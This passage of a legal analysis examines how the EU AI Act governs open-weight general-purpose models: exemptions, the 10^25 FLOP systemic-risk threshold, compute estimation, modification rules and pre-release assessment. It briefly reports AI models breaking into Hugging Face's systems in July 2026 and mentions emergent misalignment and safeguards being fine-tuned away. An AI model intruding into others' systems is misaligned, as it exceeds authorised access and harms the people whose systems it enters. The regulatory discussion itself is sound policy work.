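A model can lose the exemption because of its licence or because it is classed as posing systemic risk. If a model below the systemic-risk tier has a disqualifying licence clause, its provider must prepare two sets of documents and, if based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Only the systemic-risk class adds a duty to test the model for dangerous capabilities. For Meta or Moonshot, these extra duties may be a small burden compared with the benefit of keeping large competitors from using a model freely.

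A systemic-risk classification restores the duties that the open-source exemption removes and adds those of Article 55. Switching from a restrictive licence to MIT, or adding a commercial restriction, would not change these duties. Moonshot's duties for K3 therefore depend far more on how the model is classified than on its licence's cloud clause.

### Does transparency explain the rule?

The Commission argues that publishing an open model already provides transparency. This argument is strongest for the information owed to downstream companies, because anyone building on the model can run it, test it and read the published usage information.

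The argument that publishing a model already provides what these duties require is weaker for the technical documentation, because weights do not reveal how the developer tested the model or how much energy the training used. The argument hardly applies to the authorised representative, since publishing a model does not give the authorities a contact in Europe. The wish to spare open developers expense better explains these parts of the exemption.

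Systemic-risk models lose the exemption, even though it lifts only paperwork and a very large model with public weights is no less transparent than a small one. The European Commission's *Recital 104* accepts that such a model may be transparent and states only that this is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse its provider. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* gives risk as the reason, since being open-source does not sufficiently reduce the dangers of the most powerful models. That risk justifies the safety duties but does not, by itself, justify requiring the documents.

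A better explanation is that the documents help the Commission supervise the safety duties. The Commission can hardly judge a provider's risk assessment without a record of how the provider trained and tested the model. The representative also helps with supervision, because Article 54 requires it to verify that the provider complies with Article 55 where that article applies. Cost also matters less here, since a developer that can pay for a training run above 10^25 FLOP can afford to document it.

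### Criticism from the open-source side

inno3's *Open Source and AI*, by a consultancy that specialises in open source, calls the Act's exclusion of free and open AI systems "largely formal", because the copyright policy and the training summary remain. This runs the two exemptions together, as the exclusion concerns systems and the remaining duties concern models. The practical complaint is still fair: a group that releases an open general-purpose model commercially cannot simply ignore the Act. The lawmakers' answer, that an open licence reveals little about data and copyright, is strong for models whose developers keep their data secret but weaker for projects that publish all of it.

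inno3 also objects that the Act's definition of open source is too loose, since it guarantees neither access to the training data nor the practical possibility of reproducing the model. The Open Source Initiative's own definition of open-source AI, from 2024, asks for more: the training code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The compulsory training summary meets part of this objection, but nobody could rebuild a model from it. On the other hand, a stricter test would disqualify many models with Apache or MIT licences, and their developers would then have less reason under the Act to avoid commercial restrictions.

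Open-source advocates won a concession on documentation for models that lose the exemption. Providers must document these models, and early drafts of the Code of Practice included a template that required an acceptable-use policy, which a developer whose licence permits every use does not have. Osborne reports that, after the advocates objected, the March 2025 draft let providers answer "none exists".

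## How a model is classified as posing systemic risk

According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to that. Neither criterion depends on the model's licence.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The Commission may add benchmarks and other indicators through delegated acts, which are supplementary rules that the Parliament or the Council can block. Until it does, under its guidelines, a provider must notify the Commission only if its model passes 10^25 FLOP or if it modifies someone else's systemic-risk model on a very large scale.

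A model is classified as posing systemic risk as soon as it meets the capability condition, even without a decision by the Commission, and its provider's extra duties apply from then on.

Under the Commission's reading of the capability test, the level of capability needed to count as "most advanced" rises as models improve, while the threshold for the compute presumption stays at 10^25 floating-point operations until it is amended. A model can therefore fall well behind the most capable models and still be above the compute threshold.

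### From estimate to notification

The Commission expects a provider to estimate its total training compute before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest. If the estimate is lower, the provider must track its actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's lifecycle, because later fine-tuning could take the total over the threshold.

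*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that developers are usually sure one to three weeks before the final training run that they will pass the threshold. Article 52 requires only one notice, but the study recommends a second, more detailed one after training and a third once the model is final.

The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the provider arrived at it. Providers submit it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Office therefore learns a model's estimated compute, often months before the model exists, but not what the model will be able to do. The guidelines' list of what a notification must contain also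 does not include whether the provider intends to publish the weights.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission, it can designate the model as posing systemic risk and fine the provider. The provider's duties then apply retroactively from when the model met the condition.

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model passes the threshold can still argue that it should not be classified as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider may submit its arguments with the notification and bears the burden of proving that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risks because of its specific characteristics.

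The more promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The Commission wants benchmark results or, if the model does not exist yet, forecasts based, for example, on how smaller versions improved with more compute. It also strongly advises providers to describe the architecture, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model is expected to use. It then compares the model with the best ones at the time of notification and considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The argument is therefore more likely to succeed for a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one at 10^26.

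The timing makes this difficult. Erben and colleagues point out that a provider can demonstrate little about a model it has not yet trained, and suggest that it compare the design with existing models. This is much easier for an old model. If Meta first notifies Llama 3.1 405B shortly before its deadline of August 2027, it will be able to show that the three-year-old model is far behind the leading models, even though training it took almost four times the threshold compute.

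A provider can also accept that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it still presents no systemic risk. The Commission does not allow a provider to rely on existing or planned safeguards for this argument, though these safeguards count towards the duty to reduce the model's risks. A company that hosts its model therefore gains no advantage, when models are classified, from filters that an open-weight developer could not impose on downloaded copies.

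The Commission must give reasons for its decision. Before it rejects a provider's arguments, it sends the provider a draft of the decision and lets the provider comment and see the file. The provider's duties continue in the meantime, and if the Commission rejects the arguments, those duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. A provider that publishes its weights while the Commission is still deciding therefore cannot put off the risk assessment.

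If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when the Commission informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially or if the information it gave turns out to have been seriously incomplete or wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. The provider of an open-weight model could therefore acquire safety duties after publishing the weights.

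### Designation by the Commission

Designation is meant for models that the compute threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It has had this power since 2 August 2025.

The European Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which range from the number of parameters to market reach. The criteria include compute, so the Commission can take into account a total just under 10^25 FLOP. The Commission has also indicated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that power AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, though it calls its views on agents preliminary.

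Market reach is hard to measure for open-weight models because a company that runs a downloaded copy doesn't have to register with anyone. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a way to measure it. Its rationale is that some harms, such as those from biased output, become systemic when very many people use a model.

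A provider whose model the Commission designates on these criteria must meet the extra obligations only from the moment it learns of the decision. After six months it can request a reassessment, but it must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 provides this procedure only for designated models, not for models that entered the class by passing the threshold and have since become outdated.

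The Commission must also publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Calculating training compute

Outsiders can estimate a language model's training compute from two numbers, if the developer publishes them. During training, the computer passes each token of text forward through the network, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. It then works backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more. This gives the formula

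C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters active for each token, and D is the number of training tokens.

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Erben and colleagues made a more detailed calculation that includes the extra computation long texts require, and got 4.06 × 10^25. The simple formula is therefore accurate enough to show that this model is well above the threshold.

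DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its network contains many smaller sub-networks, and each token passes through only a few of them. The model has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This is a third of the threshold. With all 671 billion parameters in the formula, the result would be 6 × 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3 would appear to have used more compute than Llama. The Commission's guidelines define the first number in the formula as total parameters, but they give that formula only for dense models. For other designs, they count the operations that training performs, which means counting active parameters, as Erben and colleagues recommend.

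Most of the large Chinese open-weight models are of this type. Moonshot's Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active, and training it on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its 2026 successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 trillion parameters, but its training compute also depends on how many of them are active and how many tokens it was trained on. If K3 used the same share of its parameters per token as K2, about 90 billion would be active, and training would pass 10^25 FLOP after roughly 19 trillion tokens. That is only about a fifth more than Moonshot used for K2, so K3 could easily be above the threshold.

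Providers can also calculate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. Meta used 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3.1 405B, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of peak speed, which is within the usual range, a training run on that cluster passes the EU threshold in about 18 days.

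The guidelines let providers choose their method if they believe the estimate is accurate to within 30%. This leaves some discretion near the threshold, since a reported 8 × 10^24 FLOP could be as much as 1.04 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They proposed that providers report both results and that regulators use the geometric mean, but the Commission did not adopt this.

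Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can easily check part of the calculation by counting the model's parameters, but they cannot tell from the weights how many tokens the developer used in training. Erben and colleagues suggest looking for models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, and protecting employees who expose false figures.

They also point to the technical documentation, in which providers must record training compute. This helps less with open-source models below the systemic-risk class, because their providers are exempt from keeping a record of compute even though the exemption depends partly on compute being low. The guidelines partly fill this gap with an expectation that providers document the assumptions behind their estimates, and the Commission can request information.

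### What counts towards the total

The threshold applies to "cumulative" compute, which includes more than the main training run. The Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, with several exceptions.

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters, including fine-tuning by the provider | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that the public cannot access | Yes |
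| Training other models whose weights the provider merges into this one or uses as its starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Testing the model, including adversarial testing | No |
| Experiments that contribute only through what the researchers learn from them | No |
| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training | No |

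Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for use in training. If a provider generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, because the provider needed them all to find the ten. Compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because developers may be unable to distinguish that data from other online data. Erben and colleagues would also have excluded all synthetic data that can be reused for other models, though they acknowledged that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

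The Commission also counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision. Switching to less precise arithmetic can make training faster and cheaper, but it does not bring a model under the threshold.

### The distillation gap

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "parent" model. The student can acquire much of the parent's ability with a fraction of the compute. Because the compute used to train the parent does not count toward the student's total, a capable student can stay far below the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

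Suppose a company used 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent model with 400 billion active parameters. It then uses the parent to generate a trillion tokens of private training text for a student model. Generating text requires only the forward pass, which takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the student's total. The student has 30 billion active parameters and trains on ten trillion tokens, including the parent's text, which takes 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The total is 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the threshold. If the company also had to count the parent's training compute, the total would be more than five times the threshold.

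The guidelines do not explain the exclusion, but there are practical reasons for it. A developer that uses another company's model through an API will usually not know how much compute was used to train it. Erben and colleagues add that it is exceptionally difficult to determine how much of a model's improvement comes from the compute spent on the models that helped train it. Counting the parent model's full training compute toward every student model would also bring very small models into the systemic-risk class.

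Distillation is one of several techniques that weaken the link between compute and capability. Erben and colleagues cite a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning on synthetic data, at about 2% of the original training cost. They also note that small models seem to lack larger models' flexibility across subjects. A distilled model that matches the original on one test may therefore not match it generally, and these techniques probably weaken the link less than individual benchmark results suggest.

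The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may not need to, because a model with high-impact capabilities meets the first condition of Article 51 whatever its compute. But there are no official benchmarks for such capabilities, so in practice the original developer has to notify the Commission only if the model passes the compute threshold.

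Designation is a particularly poor remedy for an open-weight student model. The Commission would normally have to notice the model first, most likely after release, when people have tested it. The provider's extra duties would begin only when the Commission informed it of the decision, and by then copies would be in circulation. Designation also requires equivalence to the most advanced models, so a student that reproduces the capabilities of last year's leading model may not qualify, however dangerous it is.

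Official benchmarks would help, since a provider could run them before release. A study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* proposes using principal components analysis to combine results from diverse benchmarks into a few overall measures of capability. The Commission could then identify high-impact capabilities without relying on compute. The European Commission (2025) presented this study and five related ones in October 2025 as scientific groundwork, and is not bound by them.

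### The dispute over the threshold

The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) stated that "a handful of companies" developed models with systemic risk, and that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. One company can release several models, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the systemic-risk class has clearly outgrown the group that the Commission described.

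The cause is the growth in training compute, which rose four- to fivefold a year for notable models between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. If that rate had continued, a threshold set among the leading models of December 2023 would have needed to rise to between 6 × 10^26 and 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP by December 2026 to keep the same position relative to the leading models. The study's forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 FLOP ranged from 25 to 2,007 for dates between August 2025 and August 2026. That range is too wide for planning, but even 25 models would be a lot for the AI Office to examine closely.

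Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26. They think compute is best used to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and that the current threshold also covers older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. They considered tying later thresholds to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its size, but warned that this would make planning harder for developers and might tempt leading companies to disclose their figures strategically. They preferred continuous assessment by a specialised public body.

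The argument for lowering the threshold is that better algorithms and data let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute each year. If the aim is to catch every model that could, for example, help someone make a weapon, a fixed threshold will miss more of them over time, and a higher one would miss even more. Erben and colleagues acknowledge this, but would use other regulation to address the spread of older capabilities and lower the threshold only as a last resort. Their position fits the Act's definition, which refers to the most advanced models. It is less reassuring for open-weight models, because they are no less capable after newer models overtake them, and anyone can still download them.

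Recital 111 in the Act's preamble, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, provides that thresholds and benchmarks "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". This might justify a lower threshold for models whose weights the provider intends to publish, though the present threshold treats them the same as other models.

Governments have mostly pushed for a higher threshold. France and Germany wanted one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief the member states that September and preferred to keep the revision separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

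The Commission made reviewing the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to a change, and Article 51, as consolidated on 27 July 2026 after that month's amending law, still sets the threshold at 10^25.

*EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that the same note gave low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models. This does not stop the Commission from designating models, which it can already do under the current Annex XIII. The low priority would matter more if the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, because the presumption would no longer cover Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or any other open-weight model below the new threshold. The Commission would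 then have to designate such models one by one if it wanted their developers to assess the risks.

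## Who is responsible once the weights have been published

The AI Act places the duties for a systemic-risk model on its provider. Once the weights are published, many other people soon host the model, fine-tune it, build products on it and take it into markets its developer never meant to serve. Under the European Commission's guidelines, very few of them count as providers. The original developer usually remains the model's only provider, even though it no longer controls the copies.

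### Hosts and product makers

A cloud company that downloads the weights and rents out access to them should not count as a provider, and neither should a repository that only stores the files, because the developer already placed the model on the market by uploading it.

The rules are less clear when a company gives the model a new name. Under Article 25 of the Act, a company that puts its own brand on a high-risk AI system becomes the system's provider. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, want to extend this rule to models. They argue that a firm that offers its staff an open model under a name that includes its own, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", becomes the model's provider, but that it could avoid this by choosing an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The Act's definition of a provider makes the extension doubtful, since a provider must also have developed the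 model or had it developed.

Practitioners have been less strict. *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (Endal, Vcric and colleagues, 2025) describes an IT company that sells a chatbot platform built on OpenAI's GPT-4 under its own name. The company concluded that it was not a model provider because its only additions, instructions and a search through customers' documents, did not significantly change the model's risk.

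A company that builds a published model into a product is the provider of an AI system, while the developer remains the provider of the model. The company may still have heavy duties if its product is high-risk. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of a recruiting tool that uses a general-purpose chatbot system to rank job applicants. The tool's maker becomes the provider of a high-risk system, but those duties cover the tool, not the systemic risks of the underlying model.

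Commentators disagree about when a company that uses a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system. Hacker and Holweg think an employer does so as soon as its HR department screens a few candidates with ChatGPT. CERRE finds it unclear whether HR staff become providers when they use a general assistant to summarise CVs, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on how responsibility is divided along the AI value chain.

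### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning raises a different problem because it changes the weights. The Act's preamble says that modifying an existing model can produce a new one, but the Act does not specify when the developer who modifies it becomes a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) traces this uncertainty to the lack of a clear definition of an AI model.

According to the Commission, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The test applies only to outsiders, who are usually easy to identify when the weights are published because the Commission considers control over the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model.

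Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a modifier would have to use a third of that, about 1.3 × 10^25. That is more than the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 for a new model. Compute rises in proportion to training tokens, so the modifier would need about 5.2 trillion tokens, also a third of what Meta used. Even on Meta's cluster of 16,384 chips, this would take about three weeks.

Ordinary fine-tuning is nowhere near this. The table applies the formula 6 × parameters × tokens to Llama 3.1 405B.

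| Modification | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of original compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10,000 hospital letters of 1,000 tokens each | 10 million | 2.4 × 10^19 | 0.00006% |
| Fine-tuning on a large specialist collection | 1 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 0.006% |
| Extended training in a new language | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 0.6% |
| Modification at the threshold | 5.2 trillion | 1.3 × 10^25 | 33% |

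If a modifier cannot be expected to know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant general threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model (a third of 10^25) and about 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The fallback is stricter than the main rule for every model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. If the original took 10^26, for example, the fallback is a tenth of the main rule's threshold. A developer that keeps such a model's compute secret therefore lowers the amount of compute at which modifiers become providers, though a modifier of a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would still have to train it on about 1.4 trillion tokens to reach the fallback threshold.

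The Commission chose a relative threshold because training on the same data takes more compute when the model is larger, so a fixed number could treat two people who made the same change differently. The April 2025 draft used a fixed number, about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, according to the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran. Someone fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B would have reached that with 1.2 billion tokens.

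### Small changes with large effects

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the test, which it calls "primarily forward-looking". It expects more modifiers to qualify as they use more compute.

The test's weakness is that compute measures how much someone trained a model, not what they trained it to do. Hacker and Holweg cite research showing that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which a model's behaviour changes significantly and unexpectedly. They give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech. If the organisation is not a provider, it has no duty to evaluate the result. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning, and the rules for high-risk systems do not cover a general chatbot, so possibly nobody would have to assess the new model.

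In principle, the Commission could still treat such an organisation as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, as Endal and colleagues point out. But the Commission's own *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that had relied on the FAQ would have a good argument against a fine.

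The rule may also miss training that is split between companies or into several modifications. According to Hacker and Holweg, the draft contained a second test, which made a modifier the provider of a systemic-risk model if adding its compute to the original developer's took the total past 10^25 FLOP. The final rules for modifiers omit this test. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another modifies it using 2 × 10^24. The total is above 10^25, but the second company has used only 22% of the original compute, so it does not meet the one-third test. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines also do not settle whether one company's successive modifications are counted together, and advises modifiers to keep a running total.

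### What a qualifying modifier owes

A modifier that becomes a provider has baseline duties only for its own changes. It must document the modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If it is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, unless the open-source exemption applies.

If the original model was a systemic-risk model, the Commission presumes that the modified one is too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet the duties of Article 55. The Commission does not limit these duties to the modification. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because nobody can test a fine-tune for dangerous capabilities separately from the model it is part of.

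Endal and colleagues point out a further difficulty with older models, whose original providers may not have to comply until August 2027. A company that made a very large modification to Llama 3.1 405B today might have to assess the modified model's risks without documentation from Meta, which does not yet have to provide it.

### Whether the original developer answers for other people's changes

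Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify who is responsible for a modification below the threshold. Orrick infers from this that the original provider remains responsible, even though someone else made the change.

The Commission's justification for the one-third rule partly supports this reading. The Commission argues that the original provider of a systemic-risk model cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which suggests that a provider can foresee the effects of at least some smaller ones. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's use, not just its development. A developer that publishes weights should therefore expect people to fine-tune away the model's refusals and include this in its own risk assessment.

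The most plausible reading of the rules is that the developer must deal with foreseeable kinds of modification before release and as new evidence appears, but need not evaluate or document every version other people make. The Commission counts later work as part of the original model's lifecycle only if the provider does it or has someone do it on its behalf. Hacker and Holweg argue that the original provider should generally not be liable for problems that come solely from someone else's customisation, unless, for example, it failed to warn of known limitations. The developer would also rarely be able to evaluate every version. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* states that the company cannot see what people put into a downloaded Llama model or what comes out, unless they send it to Meta or publish it.

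Orrick's remedy is for providers to use contracts, which could require licensees to report modifications, accept audits, limit their fine-tuning and pay any fines they cause. The provider of an ordinary open model could lose its open-source exemption by adding such terms. Systemic-risk models don't qualify for that exemption, so their providers can add the terms without giving up anything under the Act. The terms would be useful against a large company that wants to keep a good relationship with the provider, but the provider cannot audit someone who downloaded a copy anonymously.

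### Keeping a model out of the EU

A foreign developer can become a provider in the EU without dealing with anyone there. Suppose a Korean laboratory supplies a model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into an app and sells the app in Spain. The Commission considers the model placed on the EU market once the app arrives in Spain, and the laboratory is the model's provider.

The laboratory can avoid this if it excludes, "in a clear and unequivocal way", the model's distribution and use in the EU. The exclusion must also cover products intended for the EU. If the Singapore company sells its app in Spain anyway, it becomes the provider of the model as well as the app.

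That could be a very heavy burden, and for a systemic-risk model it would include the duties of Article 55. The company could run the tests because it has the weights, but it could hardly summarise training data it had never seen or document a training process it knew nothing about. The guidelines limit a modifier's baseline duties to its modification but give this company no similar relief. It would need help from the developer, which has little reason to provide it after just excluding the EU.

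Excluding the EU is harder for a developer that publishes its weights. A licence term may not be enough if people in the EU can still download the model, because the upload itself places the model on the market. The developer can block European downloads, but someone elsewhere can upload the files again. The guidelines cover a company that builds an excluded model into a product, but they do not cover a person who only reposts it, and that person has not developed anything.

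### The Llama restriction

Meta decided in July 2024 not to release in the EU its upcoming multimodal Llama model, which would accept images as well as text (Silicon UK, *Meta Refuses EU Release Of Multimodal Llama AI Model*). When Llama 3.2 came out that autumn, its acceptable use policy contained the restriction, and Hugging Face displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access from the EU (Durner, *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*).

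Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the restriction, withholding the licence to the multimodal models from "an individual domiciled in, or a company with a principal place of business in" the EU. An exception lets people in the EU use finished products that contain the models. The clause does not cover text-only models. When ptrdvn asked on Hugging Face whether Llama 3.3 70B could be used in the EU (*Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*), Meta replied that the model was text only.

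The clause therefore depends on where the licensee is based, not on where the model is used. A start-up in Munich may not build a product containing the multimodal models. According to Meta's FAQ, a company based outside the EU may sell such a product to European customers, and may even have staff in its EU office work on it.

Meta's restriction keeps European developers from using the Llama 4 models, but it probably does not free Meta from the Act. The Commission asks for an exclusion that covers products intended for the EU, and Meta expressly allows such products. If an American company builds Llama 4 into an app and sells it in Germany, the guidelines suggest that Meta, not the American company, is the model's provider.

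### Replacing compute with risk

Hacker and Holweg propose keeping the one-third rule but adding a second way to become a provider. A modifier would also carry out "consequence scanning", a short structured review of what could go wrong. If the review found major new risks, the modifier would become a provider even if it had used little compute. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass the review, but fine-tuning on hate speech would not. Article 55 would apply only if the change affected systemic risks. They considered requiring full tests after every fine-tune, which would fit the Act's logic better, but thought this too burdensome for many companies.

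In a more technical study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to estimate how much a modification changes a model's behaviour. One compares the capabilities of the original and modified models, or their answers to the same questions. The other uses indirect signs, such as the compute and data used for the modification. The Commission acknowledges that the series of studies to which this one belongs informed its guidelines, but it based its own test on compute, one of the indirect signs.

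Comparing a modified model directly with the original suits open-weight models, because anyone can download the original and run both versions on the same questions. Regulators would still have to decide which questions matter and how much the answers must differ for the modified model to count as new. An average over many tests could miss the most important change, such as a model that answers every other question as before but no longer refuses to help with a weapon.

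Hacker and Holweg's test has a different weakness, since it relies on modifiers to examine their own work. A hospital or a bank would probably do so honestly, but someone who removes a model's safeguards to misuse it would not. The AI Office may never learn who that person is.

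## Risk assessment and evaluation before release

Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and to conduct and document adversarial testing. Article 55(1)(b), as reproduced on activemind.legal, requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from "the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model.

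Neither point sets a deadline, specifies a test or defines an unacceptable level of risk. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice supply most of these details. Timing matters more for open weights than for a hosted model because the provider cannot recall the weights after uploading them.

### When the duties begin

The European Commission considers a model's lifecycle and the duty to assess its risks to begin with pre-training, the main training run. Smaller experiments before that run are not part of the lifecycle. The Commission expects more thorough risk assessment before key decisions.

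A company becomes a provider only when it places a model on the market. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development activity before that point, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models still being used for research, development or prototyping. Read literally, these provisions impose no duties on a company halfway through a training run, because it is not yet a provider.

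IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* takes this literal view, treating the Act as regulating only models on the EU market. Lexis+, a legal research service, points out that the Commission accepts in its questions and answers that some duties relate to development. A provider must document training and testing, reduce the sources of systemic risk, and notify the Commission if it expects to pass the compute threshold.

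*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) offers a way to reconcile the provisions. On its reading, development work alone does not bring a company under the Act, but the company must comply once that work leads to a release. The provider of a covered model can also have duties that apply before its public release, and Pistillo gives Article 55 as an example.

On this view, a company has obligations only if it publishes its model, but it must then be able to show that it assessed the risks beforehand. This is probably the best reading, since point (b) expressly includes risks from development. It also avoids an odd result of the literal view, under which the assessment of an open-weight model would start just as the provider loses control of it. The early notification requirement is harder to explain, because notification can be due months before it is certain that the company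 is a provider.

It is still unclear which work Article 2(8) exempts. Pistillo leaves open whether the exemption covers only experiments and planning, or also pre-training and the fine-tuning that follows. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a short version of the argument from an AI safety organisation, gives only experimentation and planning as an example of work that does not trigger the Act. Another copy of the text adds pre-training and post-training, and places all of this work outside the Act's scope. If that were right, the exemption would cover most of what the Commission includes in a model's lifecycle before release.

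The Act's obligations may begin before release, when a provider uses a model internally. According to the European Commission's 2024 questions and answers, a provider also places a model on the market by building it into its own AI system and putting that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes does not cover systemic-risk models. Pistillo therefore thinks the Act can apply once a company's staff in the EU use a system built on such a model, though he calls the question open. Internal use can begin long before release, as with GPT-4, which was available inside OpenAI six months before it was available to the public.

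Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, returned to the question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. OpenAI had reported that a research model it used only internally played the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. Under Pistillo's reading, an open-weight developer with European staff could have to complete the full assessment before using the model internally, well before uploading the weights.

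### The Code's procedure

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) turns Article 55 into ten commitments, which apply only to signatories. Commitments 1 to 4 and 7 cover assessment and reporting.

Signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, throughout the model's lifecycle at trigger points they choose in advance. These might be dates, amounts of training compute or stages of development. Measure 1.2 also requires a full assessment at least once before the model goes on the market.

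| Step | Measures | What the provider produces | Who receives it | By when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Framework | 1.1 to 1.4 | A policy for managing systemic risk across its models | AI Office, unredacted | Final within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release; sent within five business days of becoming final |
| Identifying risks | 2.1, 2.2 | A list of systemic risks, with scenarios | AI Office, through the Model Report | Work complete before release |
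| Analysing risks | 3.1 to 3.4 | Test results, risk models, and estimates of probability and severity | AI Office, through the Model Report | Work complete before release |
| Accepting or rejecting the risk | 4.1, 4.2 | A decision on whether to proceed | AI Office, through the Model Report | Before release |
| Model Report | 7.1 to 7.5, 7.7 | A report on one model's risks and protections | AI Office, normally unredacted | By release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions |
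| Updated Model Report | 7.6, 7.7 | A new version with a list of changes | AI Office | Within five business days of becoming final; at least every six months for the provider's most capable models, with exceptions |

### The Safety and Security Framework

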